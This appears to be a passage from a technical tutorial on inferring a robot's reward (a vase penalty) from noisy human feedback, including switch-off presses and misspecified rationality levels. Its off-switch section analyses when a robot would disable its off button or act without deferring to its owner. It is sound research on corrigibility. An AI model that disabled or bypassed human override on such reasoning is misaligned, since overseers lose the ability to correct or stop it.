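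When people give the feedback, one wrong answer can leave a robot that assumes β = ∞ worse off than no feedback at all. Suppose the robot starts with a uniform prior over penalties from 0 to 12, so that its average is 6, the true value. It correctly takes any detour of fewer than 6 extra steps. Then the owner clicks on the wrong recording and picks the shortcut over a detour of two steps. The robot concludes that w is at most 2, and its average falls to 1. It will now break the vase to save two steps, at a regret of 4 each time. More feedback doesn't repair the error, since the owner's next detour of more than two steps will contradict the conclusion that w is at most 2.

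Large finite values of β cause a milder form of the same problem. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by Δ, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β·Δ), so it shrinks exponentially as the learner's β increases. For the wrong click, Δ is 4, and the likelihood of the true penalty is 0.27 at β = 0.25, 0.018 at β = 1 and two in a billion at β = 5.

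The robot can recover from a wrong click as long as β is finite. At β = 1, the wrong click multiplies the odds of a worthless vase, relative to w = 6, by 49. Each correct answer to the same question divides them by 8.2, so two correct answers just outweigh the mistake. At β = 5, two correct answers also bring the odds back to about even, but until then the robot is almost certain that the vase is worthless and will act accordingly.

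## Reading a switch-off as evidence about the penalty

A person who sees a robot heading for a vase may have no time to show it a better path and may hit the off button instead. Jeon and colleagues observe that this looks like a very sparse signal, and that earlier work had not specified how to learn a reward from it. The press indicates that something was wrong but not what the robot should have done. It also cuts the path short, so a modeller has to decide how to value the unfinished path and what to conclude from runs in which nobody pressed the button.

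Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 8 this time, instead of 20. The robot has just turned into a corridor, four steps from the goal, and the vase stands on the next step. The penalty w is 0, 3, 6 or 9 with equal probability, so its average is 4.5. (With a goal worth 20, carrying on would be worth 16 − w, and switching the robot off would make sense only for penalties above 16.)

### Off or carry on

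Jeon and colleagues give the person two options, pressing the button or doing nothing. Doing nothing stands for the path the robot was going to take. "Off" stands for the path so far, followed by standing still for the rest of a fixed time horizon. If standing still costs nothing, it is worth 0, while carrying on is worth 8 − 4 − w = 4 − w, so

P(off | w) = σ(β(w − 4))

| Feedback | w = 0 | w = 3 | w = 6 | w = 9 | Average penalty |
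|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 4.50 |
| Off (β = 1) | 0.008 | 0.124 | 0.408 | 0.460 | 6.96 |
| Off (β = 0.25) | 0.128 | 0.208 | 0.295 | 0.369 | 5.72 |
| Off (β = 1), idle steps cost 1 each | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.139 | 0.853 | 8.53 |
| Nothing (β = 1) | 0.534 | 0.398 | 0.065 | 0.004 | 1.61 |

A switch-off is stronger evidence about the penalty than a disapproval, which only ranks the shortcut below a detour. Someone who switches the robot off gives up the reward of 4 that it would have earned from the rest of the task, which suggests that they value the vase at least that much. With an infinite β, the switch-off becomes the constraint w ≥ 4.

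The fourth row shows how much the average penalty depends on the reward for being switched off. Taken literally, the task reward also subtracts 1 for each of the four steps the robot spends switched off. Being off is then worth −4, the formula becomes σ(β(w − 8)), and the same press raises the average penalty to 8.53, because the owner appears to have given up more reward to save the vase. If the time horizon runs for ten more steps instead of four, the average is 8.84. The horizon is often set arbitrarily, but here it changes the penalty the robot learns.

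Standing still can also be harmful. If each time step on a rug carries a penalty, a robot that stops one step from the edge keeps incurring the penalty until the horizon ends, instead of stepping off. Under this grounding, a panicked press of the off switch is evidence that the owner doesn't mind the robot being on the rug.

The meaning of a press also depends on the owner's other options. Suppose the corridor is wide enough for the owner to push the robot round the vase, which takes two extra steps. Pushing would be worth 2, which is better than switching off for every value of w. If we model switching off, pushing and doing nothing as a single choice with β = 1, the press looks like a mistake whatever the vase is worth, and it raises the average penalty only to 5.98.

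In Jeon and colleagues' model, the person first picks a type of feedback and then an option within it. They simulated a grid with lava in which the person could correct the robot or switch it off. In a layout where every correction led through lava, the person switched the robot off, and the robot that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad. In a layout where a correction was the better choice, the person's choice to correct the robot instead of switching it off was evidence that reaching the goal mattered.

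### Choosing when to stop

Ghosal and colleagues let the person choose a moment instead of a yes or no. They assume that the person sees the robot's whole planned path and picks the step t at which it should end, from 0 up to the last step T. Each choice stands for the part of the path up to t, and the episode ends there:

P(t | w) = exp(β·r_w(ξ₀:ₜ)) / Σ exp(β·r_w(ξ₀:ₖ)), with the sum over k = 0, …, T

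The episode ends at the switch-off, so the robot loses no reward for idle time and incurs no further penalty if it stops on a rug. In the corridor, the five stopping points are worth 0, −1 − w, −2 − w, −3 − w and 4 − w. The only sensible choices are to stop the robot at once or let it finish. With β = 1, an immediate stop therefore gives an average penalty of 6.96, as in the off-or-carry-on model. With β = 0.25, the average is 6.00, compared with 5.72 in that model. It is higher because a careless person might have stopped the robot at any of the five points, so stopping it at the only one that saves the vase is less likely to be luck.

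If the owner stops the robot just after the vase breaks, the learner treats the resulting path, with a broken vase and no goal, as one the owner chose with the whole plan in view. That path is worse than letting the robot finish by 5 for every value of w, so the two choices give the same evidence about the penalty. Both lower the average to 1.62. The learner therefore takes a late press as a sign that the owner cares little about the vase, even if the owner pressed the button because the vase broke.

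### Stops that become likelier as mistakes add up

Baur and colleagues drop the idea that the person is choosing between outcomes. In their model, the person watches the robot and loses patience. Each action has a suboptimality Δ, the best value the robot could have obtained from that point minus the value of what it did. The chance of a stop at step τ, given that none has happened yet, is the hazard

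h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ·Σ ρ^(τ−t)·Δ_t), with the sum over the steps t up to τ

where λ says how unforgiving the person is, and ρ, between 0 and 1, says how slowly old mistakes fade. The probability of a stop at τ is the probability of no stop at any earlier step times h(τ).

This person needs to see what the robot has done so far, but not its plan. They also need to know how good each action was compared with the best available one, which is demanding too. Suppose the robot passed a turning to a detour with two extra steps before it entered the corridor, and that it can't turn back once inside. Passing the turning was a mistake of size w − 2 if w exceeds 2, and no mistake otherwise, so the size Δ is 0, 1, 4 and 7 for the four candidates. The mistake counts from the moment the robot passes the turning, before anything breaks.

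The three models give these average penalties for three possible observations, with β = 1 in the first two and λ = 0.25 and ρ = 1 in the hazard model:

| Observation | Off or carry on | Choice of stopping time | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop just before the vase | 6.96 | 6.96 | 7.08 |
| Stop just after it breaks | 4.50 | 1.62 | 5.84 |
| No stop | 1.61 | 1.62 | 0.88 |

The models agree on the timely stop and the undisturbed run, but not on the late stop. In the off-or-carry-on model, the broken vase is part of both options, so w cancels and the average stays at 4.5. Only the hazard model treats the late press as an objection to breaking the vase. This difference matters because people react late. The delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds that MacGlashan and colleagues reported for praise and criticism would be enough for a fast robot to reach the vase. A learner with either of the other models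 should at least shift each press earlier by a typical reaction time.

A weakness of the hazard model is that it doesn't allow for accidental presses. If the robot has made no mistake, the sum is 0 and so is the chance of a stop. A single accidental press therefore rules out w = 0, as well as any other reward under which the robot's behaviour was optimal. For such penalties, the press acts like feedback with an infinite β.

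λ also cannot replace β. At β = 0, a press carries no information. As λ goes to 0, the owner presses less and less often, but the chance of a press stays proportional to the size of the mistake, and the average penalty after a timely stop rises to 7.5. With a very large λ, the owner stops every mistake at once, however small, and the average is only 6. A press is therefore stronger evidence of a high penalty when it comes from a patient owner than from one who stops the robot for small mistakes.

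### Runs that nobody stopped

In most runs the owner doesn't press the off button, and a learner that ignores those runs overestimates the penalty. Suppose the true penalty is 3 and the owner's β is 1. Carrying on is then worth 1 more than switching off, and the owner presses the button in 27% of runs. If the robot takes the same corridor ten times and the owner stops it before the vase on three of them, the average penalty inferred from the three stops alone is 7.71. Including the seven undisturbed runs lowers it to 2.99.

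The other difficulty is that a run without a stop may be incomplete evidence. Statisticians call an observation right-censored if it ended before the event occurred, so they know only that the event would have come later, if at all. Baur and colleagues treat runs without a stop this way, so the likelihood of such a run is the product of 1 − h over only the steps that the person watched. In the corridor, an owner who watches all four steps without pressing lowers the average penalty to 0.88, but one who leaves the room after not pressing at the first chance lowers it only to 2.63. The two choice models treat any silence as a decision to let the robot carry on, so a designer who uses them has to leave out the runs that nobody was watching.

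The evidence for all three models comes from simulated people. Jeon and colleagues simulated the choice between a correction and a switch-off, and the seven participants in Ghosal and colleagues' user study gave only demonstrations and comparisons. Baur and colleagues generated their stops from the hazard model itself, with ρ = 0.1, so a mistake lost nine-tenths of its weight with every step. They scored the resulting behaviour from 0 for random actions to 100 for a policy trained on the true reward. With 256 stop observations and no other feedback, the robot scored 84 and 90 in two grid worlds and 46 in a third. In a separate test with 64 observations, it scored 17, 15 and 42 in the same worlds. These results are modest for feedback that fits the model exactly, and they suggest that stops alone are a poor way to learn a penalty unless there are many of them.

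### Whether the robot leaves the button alone

So far the button has always worked. A robot that maximises reward could have a reason to disable it, since it can't reach the goal when it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when it has a reason not to. Their robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or announce the action and wait, in which case the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If π(U) is the probability that the person lets it go ahead, the advantage of waiting is

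Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

(This Δ is unrelated to the suboptimality in the hazard model.) If the person never errs, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is because the person lets good actions through and blocks bad ones. But if the robot regards switch-offs as random events unconnected to U, waiting never beats the better of the other two options.

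In the corridor, U = 4 − w, which is 4, 1, −2 or −5. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is −0.5, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. Waiting for an owner who never errs has an expected value of 1.25, because the owner allows the action only when U is 4 or 1. The expected value of waiting falls to 1.10 for an owner with β = 1 and to 0.40 for one with β = 0.25. If β is below about 0.09, waiting has a negative expected value, so the robot does better to switch itself off without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the inverse of this coefficient, so 0 in their paper means a perfectly rational person.

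The robot's incentive to wait, and so to accept the switch, also shrinks as it learns the penalty. If earlier feedback has convinced the robot that w = 3, acting is worth 1 for certain. Waiting is worth only 0.73, because an owner with β = 1 would wrongly stop the robot 27% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of a person's preferences has no reason to wait for that person if they sometimes err.

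### How much error the argument tolerates

The balance between the robot's doubt and the person's mistakes is easiest to see with two outcomes. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. A person who makes the wrong decision with probability e lets the good action through with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

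0.6·(1 − e)·10 − 0.4·e·10 = 10(0.6 − e)

This exceeds 2 only if e is below 0.4. A noisy-rational person rarely errs when so much is at stake. Their error rate reaches 0.4 only when β falls to 0.04, so they would have to be nearly random before the robot should stop asking. But the robot acts on the β it assumes. If the person errs 10% of the time and the robot assumes 45%, it values waiting at 1.5 instead of 5 and goes ahead without asking, which gives a regret of 3.

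Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about U and any pattern of errors. They represent a fallible person as a rational one who, with some probability, wants the opposite, and this probability may differ between good and bad actions. (Their main formula, as printed, multiplies the losses by the probability that the person is right. The last line of their proof has the probability of an error, which is correct.)

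Of the person's two kinds of error, only stopping good actions can make waiting worse for the robot than acting. Let e₊ be the chance that the person stops a good action and e₋ the chance that the person lets a bad one through. In the example, waiting is better than acting if 4(1 − e₋) > 6e₊. If the owner never presses the button, the robot does exactly as well by waiting as by acting. An owner who catches every bad action can stop up to two-thirds of the good ones before acting becomes better than waiting.

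When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtain

Δ = v·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(override)

where π′ is the slope of π and an override is a decision that reverses what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is the cost of being overruled by someone whose decisions have nothing to do with U. The first is the benefit of being overruled by someone whose decisions do, and for a noisy-rational person the slope is β·π(1 − π), so it vanishes when β is 0. Their example of a person to whom the robot should not defer is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. The car is almost sure what it should do, the toddler's β is close to 0, and a big red button on the back seat would be irresponsible.

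Designers could strengthen the robot's reason to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, which increases v in the formula. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot less useful. Average reward was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduced reward more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

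The game also has only one round, and the robot's only source of information is whether the person presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) report in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that Freedman and Gleave showed the main results hold only if asking the person doesn't reduce the payoff. In the example with two outcomes, if using the person's attention reduces the payoff by 1, the highest tolerable error rate falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

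### When the owner and the robot see different things

Garber and colleagues remove the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In one of their examples, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, with these rewards for running the code:

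| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational person and a shared goal, it is sometimes best for the assistant to act without giving the person a chance to switch it off, because the person can't tell a harmless request from a dangerous one. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. When it does have such knowledge, telling the person more, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

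The same gap affects what a robot should learn from a press. Suppose its sensors show that it will narrowly miss the vase, but the owner is sure that it will hit. If the robot grounds "do nothing" in its planned path, the vase survives either way, w cancels, and the press looks like a mistake that carries no information about the penalty. If it grounds the option in the path the owner expected, the press raises the average to 6.96, as before. If the owner instead thinks a collision is only as likely as not, carrying on is worth 4 − w/2 to her, and a press at β = 1 raises the average to 7.55. She gave up the task to avoid only an even chance of breaking the vase, so she must value the vase more than if she had been sure of a collision.

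## How a wrong rationality level distorts the learned penalty

Almost every likelihood so far contains a β, which the learner has to set, often to the default of 1. If the owner's choices follow a different value, the learned penalty can be wrong, and more feedback of the same kind doesn't correct it.

### The bias in the vase case

Suppose the owner compares the shortcut with a detour of d extra steps many times. Let w and β be the true penalty and the true coefficient, and let ŵ and β̂ be the penalty that the learner infers and the coefficient that it assumes. In the long run, the owner picks the detour a fraction σ(β(w − d)) of the time. The posterior then concentrates on the penalty for which the learner's own model predicts the same fraction:

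σ(β̂(ŵ − d)) = σ(β(w − d))

Because σ always increases, the two arguments must be equal, so

ŵ − d = (β/β̂)·(w − d)

This formula follows directly from the choice model and doesn't come from a published paper.

An owner with β = 0.25 and w = 6 picks a two-step detour 73% of the time. A learner with β̂ = 1 predicts that an owner with w = 6 would pick it 98% of the time, so it attributes her many shortcuts to a low penalty and estimates ŵ = 2 + ¼·4 = 3. The robot then breaks the vase whenever the detour takes 4 steps, with a regret of 2 each time. A learner with β̂ = 0.1 predicts only 60% for w = 6, so it overestimates the penalty at ŵ = 12. The robot then walks 10 extra steps to spare the vase when the true penalty is 6, with a regret of 4.

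Both robots are still right about two-step detours, because ŵ and w are always on the same side of d. They are wrong only about detours whose length falls between ŵ and w.

The direction of the error flips when d exceeds w. When asked about an 8-step detour, the same owner picks it 38% of the time. The learner then infers a penalty of 7.5 with β̂ = 1, which is too high, and 3 with β̂ = 0.1, which is too low. At d = 10, β̂ = 0.1 gives ŵ = 0, and at d = 12 it gives ŵ = −3, as if the owner wanted the vase broken. In general, overestimating β pulls the inferred penalty towards the detour length in the question but never past it, so the error is at most |w − d|. Underestimating β pushes the penalty away from that length, and the error has no limit.

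The formula also covers other feedback with two options, and it is unchanged for a disapproval of the shortcut. For the switch-off in the corridor, the 4 that the robot would still have earned replaces d, so an owner with w = 6 and β = 0.25 leads a learner with β̂ = 1 to a penalty of 4.5. The same owner can therefore appear to have two different penalties, depending on which button she used, even before anyone combines the evidence.

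The bias arises because the learner gets its information from the rate of mistakes. An owner who never errs and answers the two-step question a thousand times shows only that w is above 2. An owner with β = 0.25 reveals the exact penalty if the learner knows β. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that noisy-rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about the reward than perfect behaviour. They also simulated people in small random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate rewards. With enough data, the learner made better inferences from people with β = 10 than from perfectly rational ones. In all these simulations the learner knew the correct model of the person. A learner with the wrong β would infer the wrong penalty from the same mistakes.

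### Questions on both sides of the penalty

If the questions involve detours of several lengths, usually no single ŵ matches the owner's choices at every length. The best-fitting penalty is then the one that predicts the right total number of detours. (Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to ŵ to zero gives this condition.) For the owner with w = 6 and β = 0.25, unlimited answers lead to these penalties:

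| Assumed β | All questions at d = 2 | All questions at d = 8 | Half at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 (true) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 3 | 7.2 |

Mixing the two lengths removes most of the error, because the two biases point in opposite directions. If the lengths lie symmetrically around the penalty, such as 2 and 10 for a penalty of 6, the biases cancel exactly for any β̂. A designer who doesn't know w can't choose symmetric lengths, but can make sure that questions fall on both sides of w by lengthening the detour until the owner starts to prefer the shortcut. Some error remains when the lengths aren't symmetric. With β̂ = 5 and half the questions at each of 2 and 8 steps, the learner estimates a penalty of 7.6 instead of 6.

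### Why the error disappears when the whole reward is unknown

This bias seems to contradict a theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), which studies learners that infer a complete reward function from a person's behaviour. The theorem shows that the noisy-rational model tolerates any error in β, meaning that with unlimited data the learned reward ranks all policies (complete rules of behaviour) in the same order as the true one. This holds even if β varies from one reward function to another. The model tolerates no other kind of error in this sense, a result that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates.

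β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, so rescaling the reward can compensate for an error in β. Suppose the vase learner doesn't know that a step costs 1 and has to infer the step cost c as well as w, from questions at d = 2 and d = 8. With β̂ = 1, the owner's choices imply w − 2c = 1 and w − 8c = −0.5, so c = 0.25 and w = 1.5. Both are a quarter of their true values, but the vase is still worth six steps, so the robot takes every detour it should. If the step cost is fixed at 1, only w can change to compensate for the error.

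Skalse and Abate also consider learners that know part of the reward, and find that this leaves their results largely unchanged. The vase case is consistent with this, because their guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner observed the person. A learner that has seen only two-step detours and infers w = 3 ranks the two paths in that corridor correctly, but ranks them wrongly in the next corridor, where the detour costs 4. Skalse and Abate show that the guarantee does not generally carry over to an environment that works differently. Their definition also requires that the learner never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model. That condition fails when the step cost is fixed and the person is asked about detours of both 2 and 8 steps, because no ŵ reproduces both fractions.

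In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between rewards and reach the same conclusion about β. They warn against comparing reward values directly, because multiplying a reward by a thousand changes its values greatly without changing any decision, while a tiny reward and its negative have similar values but rank all policies in opposite order. This objection mostly doesn't apply once the task reward is fixed, because an error in w then leads to wrong decisions. If the robot later meets detours of every length between 0 and 12 equally often, and ŵ is also in that range, its average regret is (ŵ − w)²/24.

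A designer might hope to catch a wrong β by checking how well the model predicts the owner's choices. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give some support to this. Under certain conditions,

average of (ŵ − w)² ≤ (2/c)·KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the assumed model predicts the choices of a person with the true reward, and c is a curvature constant (no longer the step cost) that says how sharply the likelihood singles out one reward. The constant matters a great deal. In the two-step question, KL is 0.51 for β̂ = 1 and 0.038 for β̂ = 0.1. The second model predicts the owner's choices 13 times better by this measure, yet its penalty is off by 6 instead of 3. At a low β̂ the likelihood is almost flat in w, so even a small mismatch in the predictions moves the estimate a long way. The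 curvature also shrinks to zero as w grows, so for this question a positive c exists only if the designer sets an upper limit on the penalty.

### The simulations

The main evidence that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it comes from simulations by Ghosal and colleagues. They used the coloured grid from their user study, with the goal in the bottom-right corner. Each of the 1,000 candidate rewards is a unit vector with one entry for each of the four tile colours. The grid has a transition noise of 0.1, so moves don't always turn out as intended.

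A simulated person with a known β gave one of three types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons or a choice of stopping time. Three learners then inferred the reward from five pieces of feedback on randomly chosen questions. The default learner assumed β = 1, the "oracle" used the true value, and the third used a value fitted beforehand to feedback for known rewards. Each learner acted on its posterior average reward, and Ghosal and colleagues scored it by normalised regret:

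regret = 1 − (R_inferred − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

R_inferred is the true reward earned by a robot that follows the learned reward, R_random is the true reward earned by one that acts at random, and R_true is the true reward earned by one that follows the true reward. A regret of 0 is perfect, and a regret of 1 is no better than random. The results are averages over 10 random reward functions and 2 random seeds.

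When the person was noisier than β = 1, the default learner, which assumed β = 1, overestimated β and had much higher regret than the other two. The learners with the fitted and true values did about equally well. When the person was more careful than β = 1, the default learner underestimated β, but its regret was about the same as that of the others. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that designers who can't estimate β accurately should err on the low side. In a further test with short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default learner's assumed β to 0.5 brought its performance closer to that of the other two, and raising it to 5 made it worse.

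Underestimating β did raise the error in the reward values themselves, which the researchers measured as the squared distance between the learned and the true vector. They attribute the difference to the fact that adding a constant to every reward can leave behaviour unchanged. A second explanation fits their set-up at least as well. The candidate vectors point in all directions, so their average is close to zero, and a learner with a low β̂ stays nearer to that average. Its learned vector is therefore too short, which raises the squared distance. But the best route depends mainly on how the four colours compare, so a shorter vector with the right direction leads to the same path. The vase learner's reward, however, contains a step cost that doesn't shrink, so moving the penalty towards the prior average changes the trade-off between vases and steps.

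In these tests, underestimating β can do nearly as well as using the true value but can't systematically beat it, because a robot that acts on its posterior average does as well as possible on average if its prior and its β are correct. (The division in the regret formula complicates this slightly.) An earlier experiment by Jeon and colleagues seems to be an exception. They tested assumed values from 0 to 10 for β₀, the coefficient for a person's choice between types of feedback, on 50 random reward functions, and the matching value didn't always give the lowest regret. However, they averaged the regret over rewards drawn from the posterior, instead of letting the robot act on the average reward, and under that rule an overconfident posterior can lower regret. The same asymmetry appeared in their results. Assuming that the person chose the type of feedback carefully did considerable harm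 when they chose at random. For people with β₀ of 2.5 or more, the assumed value made little difference to the posterior.

### Three propositions

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions. The first is that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward maximises the likelihood for any assumed β, so assuming a low β does no harm with careful people. Their proof notes that the chosen option is at least as good as every other option under the true reward, then infers that no other reward function gives the chosen option a higher value, which doesn't follow. They also treat maximising exp(β̂·r(c)) as equivalent to maximising the likelihood, which leaves out the sum in the denominator.

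The vase case is a counterexample. An owner who never errs picks the two-step detour, and the likelihood of that choice is σ(β̂(w − 2)), which keeps rising as w increases. At β̂ = 1 it is 0.982 for w = 6 and 0.99995 for w = 12. The likelihood has no maximum, so the true penalty cannot maximise it.

The proposition fails even when the questions include detours both shorter and longer than the penalty. Suppose an owner with w = 6 never errs, so they take the detours of 2, 4 and 5 steps and refuse the one of 8. These answers show that w lies between 5 and 8. The most likely penalty is 6.7 for a learner with β̂ = 1, but 15.9 for a learner with β̂ = 0.1. Someone with β = 0.1 would often get such questions wrong, so the second learner has to infer that the vase is very valuable to explain why the owner took three of the four detours.

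The proposition is true at β̂ = 0 and as β̂ goes to infinity, where every penalty that agrees with all the answers shares the maximum likelihood. For values in between, a weaker statement holds. If the person picks the best of n options, that choice has a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward. In a comparison of two options, one correct answer can therefore favour a false penalty over the true one by at most a factor of 2, but these factors multiply over many answers.

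The second proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as β̂ increases, in the sense that the entropy of its posterior falls. The proof covers only the same two extremes, and between them the entropy can fall and then rise again. Suppose the robot considers only two penalties, 3 and 12, and the owner picks the two-step detour ten times out of ten:

| Assumed β | Probability of w = 3 | Probability of w = 12 |
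|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The detour is the right choice under both penalties, so a learner that predicts few mistakes learns almost nothing from the answers. A learner with β̂ = 0.5 predicts that an owner with w = 3 will pick the shortcut 38% of the time, so ten detours in a row make it confident that w is 12. If the owner is careful and w is 3, the low β̂ has made the robot confident in the wrong penalty. Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low β because it makes a robot less confident in its conclusions, which works when the answers contain mistakes, but these answers contain none.

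The third proposition holds. It is the bound from the discussion of wrong clicks, which limits the likelihood of the true reward to exp(−β̂·Δ) after a mistake of size Δ. The proof keeps only the best option's term in the denominator, which can only make the fraction larger. The bound shrinks exponentially as β̂ grows, but the likelihood itself can rise at first. For example, in the four-way model of corrections, the hard push is the second-best option if w = 6. Its likelihood rises from 0.250 at β̂ = 0 to 0.268 at β̂ = 0.25 and then falls to 0.117 at β̂ = 1.

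This bound is the best argument for caution with large values of β̂, but there are remedies other than lowering it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model by Christiano and colleagues in which the person follows the noisy-rational formula 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. With two options, no answer then has a probability below 0.05. For the wrong click at β̂ = 5, the likelihood of the true penalty is 0.05 instead of two in a billion. The click favours a worthless vase over w = 6 by a factor of 19, and one correct answer to the same question cancels it.

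### When to err towards a low value

With little feedback, a low β̂ keeps the learned penalty close to the prior average, so its value depends on how good the prior is. Suppose the candidates are again 0, 6 and 12 with equal probability, and an owner with β = 0.25 answers the two-step question five times. The robot then meets detours of every length between 0 and 12 equally often. Its average regret per detour is:

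| Assumed β | w = 0 | w = 6 | w = 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 (true) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

If the true penalty is 6, which is also the prior average, underestimating β is better than knowing it. If the vase is worthless, underestimating β is much worse than overestimating it, because the robot keeps a penalty that the owner's answers contradict. Averaged over the three penalties, regret is 0.53 when the assumed β is four times too high and 0.57 when it is four times too low. The strong asymmetry of the grid worlds is absent here, and it reverses at the extremes, where ignoring the owner altogether gives more regret than trusting her too much.

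With more answers, the prior matters less and the bias formula increasingly determines which penalty the learner infers. If the owner answers the two-step question without limit, each wrong β̂ leads the learner to misidentify one of the three candidate penalties. A learner with β̂ = 1 mistakes a penalty of 12 for 6, so it breaks vases that it should have walked round. A learner with β̂ = 0.1 mistakes 6 for 12 and takes needless detours.

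In units of task reward, a lost vase and a needless walk of equal value count the same. A designer may still prefer needless walks because they are easy to notice and reverse. This is a good reason to set β̂ low when the robot asks about short detours that the owner usually takes, since a low β̂ then raises the learned penalty. When the robot asks about detours longer than the vase is worth, which the owner usually refuses, a low β̂ lowers the penalty and leads to more breakage. A designer who wants a safety margin can add it directly to the learned penalty, so that its size and direction don't depend on which questions the robot asked.

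## Estimating the rationality level for each type of feedback

A robot that knew how careless its owner is could correct for the bias described above, but her answers to a single question don't reveal it. Suppose she picks a two-step detour 73% of the time. The log-odds of this choice, ln(0.731/0.269), are 1.0, and under the choice model they equal β(w − 2). One equation can't fix two unknowns, and these three owners all satisfy it:

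| Owner | Detour at d = 2 | Detour at d = 5 | Detour at d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 3, β = 1 | 73% | 12% | 1% |
| w = 6, β = 0.25 | 73% | 56% | 38% |
| w = 12, β = 0.1 | 73% | 67% | 60% |

A thousand more answers at d = 2 would not distinguish an owner who answers carefully and places little value on the vase from one who answers carelessly and values it highly. Questions about detours of other lengths would, because the robot knows how much reward the extra steps lose.

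### Why choices fix only a product

The ambiguity is worse if the robot doesn't know the step cost either, because β and the reward enter the choice model only as a product. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, show that in two-player games where both players make noisy choices, a careful player with low stakes behaves exactly like a careless player with high stakes. The usual remedy is to fix the scale of the rewards by assumption. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give every vector of reward weights length one, as Ghosal and colleagues did in their grid worlds. They point out that otherwise values of β can't be compared across candidate rewards.

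In the vase case, each step costs 1, which sets the scale. The log-odds of a detour are βw − βd, a straight line in d. For the owner with β = 0.25 and w = 6, they are 1.0 at d = 2 and 0.25 at d = 5. They fall by 0.75 over three steps, so the slope gives β = 0.25. The line reaches zero at d = 6, where the owner chooses each path half the time, so the penalty w is 6.

Trying out values of β also shows this. With β̂ = 1, the answers at d = 2 imply a penalty of 3 and those at d = 5 imply a penalty of 5.25. With β̂ = 0.25, both imply a penalty of 6. The right β is the one for which the two estimates agree.

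If the step cost c is unknown, the robot can still learn that the vase is worth six steps, but not how careful the owner is. It has to assume a value for c. Virk and colleagues show that if the assumed scale is wrong, the estimated temperature, 1/β, is off by the ratio of the assumed scale to the true one, but the relative sizes of the rewards are unaffected. In their simulations, the error in the relative sizes stayed small for assumed scales from a tenth of the true one to ten times as much.

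For example, suppose the owner minds each step only half as much as the task reward implies, so that her log-odds are 0.25·(6 − 0.5d). A robot that assumes c = 1 infers β̂ = 0.125 and ŵ = 12. The penalty is right for the robot's purposes, since she would walk up to 12 steps to save the vase. But β̂ is right only in units where c = 1, so the robot can't reuse it in a task with a different reward scale.

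Virk and colleagues also prove that, once the scale is fixed, two conditions are necessary and sufficient for finding both β and w. In the vase example, the questions must include at least two detour lengths, and the owner must not pick each path half the time at every length. If she did, β would be 0 and her choices would contain no information about w.

Varying the detour length is a special case of a more general result. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), if we observe noisy-rational behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, we can either determine the reward up to an added constant or conclude that no reward fits both. That theorem assumes the noise level is known. In the vase case the constant cancels, and because the step cost is known, we can also find the noise level.

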